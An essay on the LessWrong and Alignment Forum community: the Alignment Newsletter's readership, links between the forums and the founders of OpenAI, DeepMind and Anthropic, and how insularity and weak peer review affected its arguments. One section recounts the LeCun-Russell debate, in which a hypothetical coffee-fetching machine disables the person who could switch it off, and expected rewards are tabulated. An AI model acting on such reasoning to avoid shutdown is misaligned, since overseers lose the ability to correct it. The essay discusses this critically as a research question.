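The list kept growing, as his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* records.

| | April 2019 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Number who opened it | about 450 | about 950 |
| Share who followed a link | 10–15% | about 4% |

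The last row comes to roughly 100 people in both years. Twice as many people were opening the newsletter, but no more of them went on to the original work. Shah suspected that his summaries had become good enough to replace it. He had moved from short notices about whether a paper was worth reading to longer explanations of how its results worked. He also gave whole issues to subjects such as Ajeya Cotra's forecast.

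Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, or 700 to 800 hours in the first year, though he would have spent about half of that time reading papers anyway. Ngo joined him as a writer, as did Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who later advised Elon Musk's company xAI. By 2021 nine people besides Shah could contribute, but more than half had stopped. Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read them aloud for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. The newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on it, so growth had slowed by then.

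Shah was never sure that the newsletter did any good. He got a comment on its contents only once every three or four weeks. When he surveyed readers in 2021, the 66 who responded rated it 4.47 out of 5 on average. They most often said that it helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. Judging by the names people gave, researchers in the field were more likely to reply than the typical reader, so the survey is weak evidence of what outsiders thought.

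It also covered the forums' discussions selectively. Shah often left out good MIRI-style work because he found it hard to understand. By 2021 he was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own view of alignment, and he warned readers not to treat his choices as a judgement of anyone's work.

He had considered the danger that everyone in the field would believe something only because they had all read it in the same place, but he thought this unlikely. The big idea he had repeated most was his disagreement with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture of AI risk, and plenty of researchers still held that picture. If he couldn't persuade his most devoted readers to give it up, he probably wasn't changing many minds among people who only skimmed the highlights.

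In 2019 Shah wrote that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, which would include the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He had no figures for other staff at those companies, and the newsletter was too technical to be an obvious choice for executives.

### What the founders had read

Greg Brockman reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group at Stripe, the payments company he left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Stratechery, 2026), he gives a similar account but doesn't mention LessWrong. He recalls that AI safety was mostly philosophy at the time, with some "very cool thought experiments" online, and that he ran a weekly group at Stripe to discuss them. LessWrong, MIRI and Bostrom had produced much of the writing that fits this description, so the story is probably right in substance. But the group met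 before LessWrong's revival, so the story is about the community's older work.

Brockman says more about other influences. On his blog, he traces his interest in AI to an Alan Turing paper he read around the time he learned to program. Turing suggested that people might build a machine that learns as a child does, instead of writing out every rule. Brockman tried to make a chatbot, got one that could talk convincingly about the weather, and gave up. He came back to AI in the early 2010s because the technology site Hacker News seemed to list a new use of deep learning every day. He asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions and kept being introduced to his own smartest friends from college.

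By this account, deep learning convinced Brockman that AI was coming, and the writing on safety affected what he wanted to do about it. He told Stratechery that making AI go even slightly better would be the best thing he could do with his career.

Sam Altman has given Yudkowsky far more credit. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, so his account is reliable on that point, but less so on DeepMind. He was also teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop.

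Older evidence supports part of what he said. In a blog post of February 2015, Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, doesn't mention Yudkowsky, but it starts from the community's worry about AI and ends with a plan to build it.

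Altman also praised Slate Star Codex to the *New York Times*, but the article appeared in 2021. His praise shows that he knew and admired the blog, not that it influenced the founding of OpenAI.

Musk's known contact with these ideas was mostly through Bostrom. He recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. He had at least heard of one LessWrong thought experiment, Roko's basilisk, about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. The gossip column Page Six reported in 2018 that he met the musician Grimes after planning a pun about the basilisk and finding that she had already made it. This report is second-hand, and is weak evidence that he read the forums.

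DeepMind's founders had older ties to the community. In 2011 Shane Legg answered a LessWrong user's questions about AI risk and called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. According to LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, and secured his backing there. The LittleSis passage gives no source, though Altman's remark about DeepMind's funding fits the story.

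### Anthropic

Anthropic is the only one of these companies founded while the rebuilt forums were running. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they started the company in 2021. He told Fortune in 2023 that after building GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI had come to believe that more computing power would keep improving models almost indefinitely, but wouldn't by itself give them good values.

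The first belief came from inside the companies. Amodei has described noticing that larger networks with more data kept getting better when he worked on speech recognition under Andrew Ng at the Chinese company Baidu. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers including Amodei, the physicist Jared Kaplan and several other future founders of Anthropic published measurements of how a language model's error falls as the model grows. Gwern Branwen's essay on scaling came out months later and drew on OpenAI's results, so on this subject the forums were learning from the people who would start Anthropic.

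The second belief has more mixed origins. Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah, Amodei's future co-founder, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. *Concrete Problems* took the risk of accidents seriously and acknowledged worries about superintelligence, but argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. Its examples included a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Amodei and Christiano also worked together on learning from human feedback. An idea from the forums could easily have reached Amodei through a colleague, and he would have had no reason to associate it with the forums.

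Anthropic's clearest links with the community are money and personal ties. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose fund had used the LessWrong team's software, led the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time. She told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term effective altruism. Such ties help to explain how a new company with an expensive plan and a lot of talk about safety found investors quickly, but they are weaker evidence of where its founders got their ideas.

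### Did the forums start a race?

Some critics, and some people in the community, think that discussing the dangers of AI helped to create them. One LessWrong commenter wrote that, by Yudkowsky's own admission, his main achievements had been getting a great many people interested in AI, helping OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, and making the situation dramatically worse by his own standards.

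Arguably, each company gave somebody a reason to start the next. Anyone who believes that AI is both inevitable and very dangerous has a reason to want careful people to develop it, and most people consider themselves careful. Yudkowsky's conference helped DeepMind find an early investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman and Musk, who both took the risk from AI seriously, didn't want Google to develop advanced AI first. OpenAI has published emails from February 2016 in which Musk urged the new company to hire the best people in the world and work with "a high sense of urgency". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months. Some of OpenAI's staff later came to think that they could develop AI more safely elsewhere, and they started a third company at the frontier.

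Yudkowsky accepts part of this account but blames Musk. He has written that researchers were beginning to cooperate on safety until OpenAI's launch shifted the focus to who would control AI.

The usual reply is that the companies, or others much like them, would have existed anyway. Deep learning took off in 2012, when a network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. None of that work depended on the forums. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Google, Facebook and Baidu soon had large AI laboratories, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Brockman's account of the excitement on Hacker News also suggests that a programmer in his position would have wanted to work on AI without reading about its dangers.

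Money from the community was also small compared with later investment. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly to gain some influence over its approach to safety. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years later.

This reply is convincing about whether somebody would have built powerful AI, but less so about when. A small amount of money can matter a lot to a company that nobody else will fund, as Altman says was true of DeepMind. Google had its own language models in 2022 but was slow to offer them to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, other companies rushed to compete. Without OpenAI, that rush might have come a year or several years later, though nobody can estimate the delay well.

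A second LessWrong commenter answered the first by asking who would otherwise be in the lead. Ten years earlier this commenter had expected AGI to come from finance, or from "mercenary" organisations such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and they now considered DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement. This is a fair point about the people in charge, many of whom at least worry about the right things. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's money and computers, so the alternative was less different than the commenter supposed.

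Much of the charge also concerns events before 2016. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when LessWrong was close to its lowest point. If the community helped to start them, it did so through the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom and through the conference. The best candidate for the community's influence on AI companies in 2016–2021 is RLHF, which OpenAI used to turn a program that continued text into an assistant that answered questions. RLHF made language models safer to use and much easier to sell.

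Christiano defended the research on LessWrong in January 2023. He thought simpler training on examples of good conversation would have made ChatGPT nearly as popular. He also thought that holding such methods back would only have hidden how capable the models already were, and led to a more sudden shock later. Oliver Habryka, among others, disagreed and thought the work had brought a lot of investment into AI. Christiano is probably right that somebody else would soon have made a usable chatbot. But his argument depends on an early warning being worth more than extra time, and the people who most wanted extra time thought nobody yet knew how to make AI safe.

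## Did the forums' distance from academia weaken their arguments?

Forum writers rarely had to convince anyone outside their community before they published. The Alignment Forum's founders expected comments and votes to serve as a faster form of peer review. Critics think this left a small group of like-minded people judging one another's arguments, so weak ones could last for years.

### A community that checks its own work

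Together, the complaints are that a newcomer learns the community's vocabulary, earns a reputation by using it well on the community's own sites, and then gets a job or a grant from people who know that reputation, without ever having to convince anyone who rejects the shared assumptions.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) gives recent examples. Alex Altair, who was choosing researchers for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability skip the main conferences and so "reinvent" methods that already exist. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working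 with me."

Much of the money also comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in under two years. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so even this criticism of the network came from inside it. These examples are from after 2021, but the pattern is older. Open Philanthropy had funded both MIRI and CFAR, and the Alignment Forum's moderators sometimes admitted people because they recognized their names.

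The forums had little contact with AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly worked within their own field. A small number of authors and papers connected the two fields, and removing even a few of them from the data made the separation much greater. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers said that the two groups had compatible goals but trouble finding each other. Some felt that safety researchers still dominated the meetings meant to unite them, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

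*What holds AI safety together?* gives a more favourable picture. It examined co-authorship across 200 safety papers and found many partnerships between different kinds of institution, although the big companies collaborated less with outsiders. But the compilers of the sample chose papers that people in the field considered important, partly by following LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The result shows that the field is well connected internally, which its critics would not deny.

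The separation from AI ethics probably weakened the forums' arguments somewhat. Researchers on recommendation systems and policing software were already documenting problems close to Christiano's story of companies and police forces that pursue whatever they can measure, and they could have given him real cases. But the network of papers doesn't show which field ignored the other, and AI ethics may have lost something too.

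### Ahmed's study of the field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton described the community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. A group's epistemic culture is how it produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed came to the subject as an outsider. Her earlier research included fieldwork on China's social credit system, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where she presented the work in progress.

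The paper begins with an imagined student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research from the forums. Eventually the student realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

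Ahmed and her colleagues studied forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing ideas reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that AGI is near gives a forum reader a reason to change careers, and the reader may then write safety papers or enter a competition to produce the next forecast.

The researchers thought the community had become influential because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Money helped too. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and the community survived the fund's collapse later that year. Most of this happened after 2021, so it is weak evidence of the forums' earlier influence. The study also set out to describe a culture, so it can't show how many people would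 have held the same views without that culture.

They claim that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about human extinction had merged into one community with clearly defined values and methods. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws on the study to warn about jargon, reliance on reputation and monoculture.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found them more divided on important questions than outsiders might think. This only partly answers Ahmed, because people who disagree on every answer can still be asking the same questions. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, argued for years about how fast takeoff would be, but both thought takeoff was worth arguing about.

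Some of the apparent agreement may also come from how people measure it. A commenter on the EA Forum's *Survey of AI safety* objected that organisers had invited people partly for their views, asked them to read memos by central figures, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject.

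Ahmed's paper didn't get much of an argument on LessWrong. When somebody posted its introduction there, the three replies were about its formatting.

### What the forums offered instead

For much of this period, forum writers had few other venues for their work. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". By 2021 conferences were becoming more open to alignment work, but some MIRI-style theory was still very hard to publish there.

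The forums also let in people whom a university would have ignored. Yudkowsky was self-taught, and Gwern Branwen had no academic post but saw the importance of scaling before most professors did. If the forums had only let qualified people speak, they would have excluded Branwen's forecast about language models, which was the best the community made on the subject.

Academic review has its own faults. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked. Enough of them hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. A physicist on the Alignment Forum recalled that peer reviewers had made only one useful comment across several papers, which pointed out a typo in an equation.

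But open comments worked less well than this defence suggests. One reader spent more than 40 hours on Alex Turner's paper about power, but this was exceptional. Adam Shimi, a regular contributor, argued in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) that posts rarely got feedback as deep as a proper review. The only real peer review he saw took place in private Google documents, where other readers couldn't see it. Newcomers who knew nobody had no way to get this kind of review.

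In February 2021, Shimi asked in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* which posts deserved closer scrutiny. One author offered a post that had never received any feedback. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted a third opinion on his rebuttal of a widely cited argument about working out people's values from their behaviour, because he still couldn't tell who was right. The forum had let him publish his objection immediately, but nobody had settled the question.

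In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret then reviewed some posts themselves to see what peer review for the field might look like. One sceptic, quoted in *Review AI Alignment posts*, had low hopes for reviews by ordinary forum users, saying that they were not very good at engaging with the details of posts and that typical commenters didn't know enough about machine learning to judge papers on it. No one on the forums was responsible for checking posts for mistakes, though anyone could point them out.

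### LeCun and Russell argue about coffee

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, publicly disputed one of the community's central arguments. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article for *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator", which argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in.

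LeCun posted the article on Facebook. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied with the instrumental convergence argument, that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, and said he had never seen LeCun address it. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined in. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team later copied the exchange to the forums as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Academics did most of the arguing, so the debate is a better test of an idea the forums had developed than of the forums' writers.

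Russell described a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it does so, and the machine has a button that disables the person. Its best plan is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they fight back. LeCun thought designers would obviously put safeguards in the machine's objective, as they put brakes in cars. To see how these arguments fit together, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching the machine off.

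| Version of the problem | Expected reward for leaving the person alone | Expected reward for disabling the person |
|---|---|---|
| Russell: the button always works and costs nothing | 0.99 | 1 |
| Zador: people fight back and stop the machine 5 per cent of the time | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LeCun: the objective subtracts 1 for harming a person | 0.99 | 0 |

The machine presses the button only in Russell's version. Russell insisted that he was describing the model as he had defined it, and compared Zador's reply to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right about the model, but the three of them were disagreeing about which version future machines would resemble, which can't be determined from the model.

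The participants made more progress when they discussed Facebook as an example. LeCun said that people can change an objective when it causes trouble, and that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable because Facebook had noticed the problem and fixed it. Bengio worried that mistakes by more powerful systems will do more damage and leave less time for repairs. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not.

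By the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

The forums could have added that a machine with a goal has a reason to keep it, and that MIRI had long treated designing a machine that accepts correction as an unsolved problem. Bengio came close to this point when he said that a cleverer system might foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun replied that equally powerful AI could set them. The discussion never reached the research on correction, which supports the critics' view that useful work stayed where mainstream researchers wouldn't see it. Distance from academia can't be the whole explanation, though, because Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had already explained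 the basic argument to LeCun in very simple terms.

LeCun also made a point the forums could have learned from, which was that the AI systems of the time learned from an objective in advance and then did their task "with no regards to the objective". Evan Hubinger and his colleagues had drawn a similar distinction on the Alignment Forum a few months earlier. The two sides reached these related points separately, and neither seems to have helped the other. LeCun's conclusion, that debating the safety of autonomous machines was like arguing about "the sex of angels", has held up less well now that companies sell AI agents.

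In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written for LessWrong's annual review, Turner called the debate "really, really confused" and doubted that it had changed many minds. He thought the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given what they believed about a machine's objective. This was a good way to put the question, but he also thought his own mathematics provided the grounding the debate lacked, a view he later abandoned.

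Other readers made more of an effort to understand LeCun. One, in *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more*, thought LeCun expected progress to come from tinkering and repairing, with theory following, while Russell wanted a theory first. Another concluded that most of the danger lay in subtle failures, because people would notice the obvious ones. That reader added that they would never have found the exchange if Pace hadn't copied it from Facebook.

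### Poorly checked or wrong?

An argument can be true or false regardless of how well it was reviewed. Bostrom published his account of instrumental convergence in an academic journal, *Minds and Machines*, in 2012. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad finds that Bostrom's wording moves from power being useful to agents pursuing it. If that step fails, the argument is flawed even though it appeared in a journal. Ahmed's study gives readers a reason to check the community's arguments carefully, while Thorstad's objection is a reason to doubt one of them.

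Turner's paper went through both academic and forum review. He reported that two NeurIPS reviewers were very positive and that a third found real shortcomings, which he then corrected. The forum reader's criticisms also improved the mathematics, and the reader's warning about citing the paper as proof was closer to the objection that mattered most in the end.

The clearest case of an important argument going too long without scrutiny came from inside Bostrom's own institute. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, July 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher there, said he thought the best-known arguments had received too little examination. He questioned the picture of a single "brain in a box" and discussed what would follow if AI improved smoothly, but he still wanted more people to work on the risks. In a talk on the same subject, he warned that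 if the community had taken this long to notice problems in its old arguments, it might also be bad at judging new ones.

Just after reading *Superintelligence*, one listener put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than six months at about 50 per cent. The estimate had fallen to 10 to 30 per cent by the time of the interview, and it fell to 5 to 20 per cent afterwards. Another reader thought the old arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. Garfinkel's criticism is evidence against both the quality of the community's checking and the story of a sudden leap. It does much less damage to Christiano's stories, which didn't depend on a leap.

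The same problem can affect experiments. Transformer cites a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming by AI models with the ape language studies of about 50 years ago, in which confirmation bias misled researchers. The paper treats scheming as a serious issue, but raises the concern that worried people in a close-knit community may read too much into models' odd behaviour.

### Plans for stricter review

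When Shimi proposed an alignment journal in 2021, several readers thought it would make the field more isolated. A journal on artificial general intelligence already existed, and one reader had heard safety researchers say that anything published there was probably not worth reading. Another thought the idea might make sense in one and a half to three years, once the field had more professors.

In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out plans for a journal of AI alignment research. They think forums publish quickly but give thorough expert attention only to the most popular work, machine-learning conferences review in a hurry and favour short-term gains in ability, and older journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. They also think formal review would help outsiders, who can't easily tell which forum posts specialists consider good.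 They plan to publish mostly theory at first.

It intends to pay reviewers. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent report, and another $100 for every week before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer would also get $300 to write a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, so that readers learn more than that it passed review.

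The organisers want to attract academics from outside the community, but one reader of the first announcement in *An Alignment Journal* thought it was written for LessWrong, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". An organiser answered that this was "just how we tend to talk" and promised to use more conventional language.

Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, wants rules that would apply wherever a paper appears. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, but alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something, and a test it passes 99.9 per cent of the time may miss the failure that matters. Navaie therefore proposes eight principles, under which researchers would, among other things, announce their hypotheses in advance, release their data and code unless that would be dangerous, and get at least one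 independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim.

In a first check on current practice, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a test could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person did the scoring. Navaie also finds independent replication uncommon in mainstream AI, so the result doesn't show that the forums lowered standards, and moving the research into universities would not by itself fix the lack of independent testing.

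The new journal has no plans yet to publish replications of experiments. One organiser thought replications mattered less in AI than in the physical sciences, but said the editors could decide otherwise.
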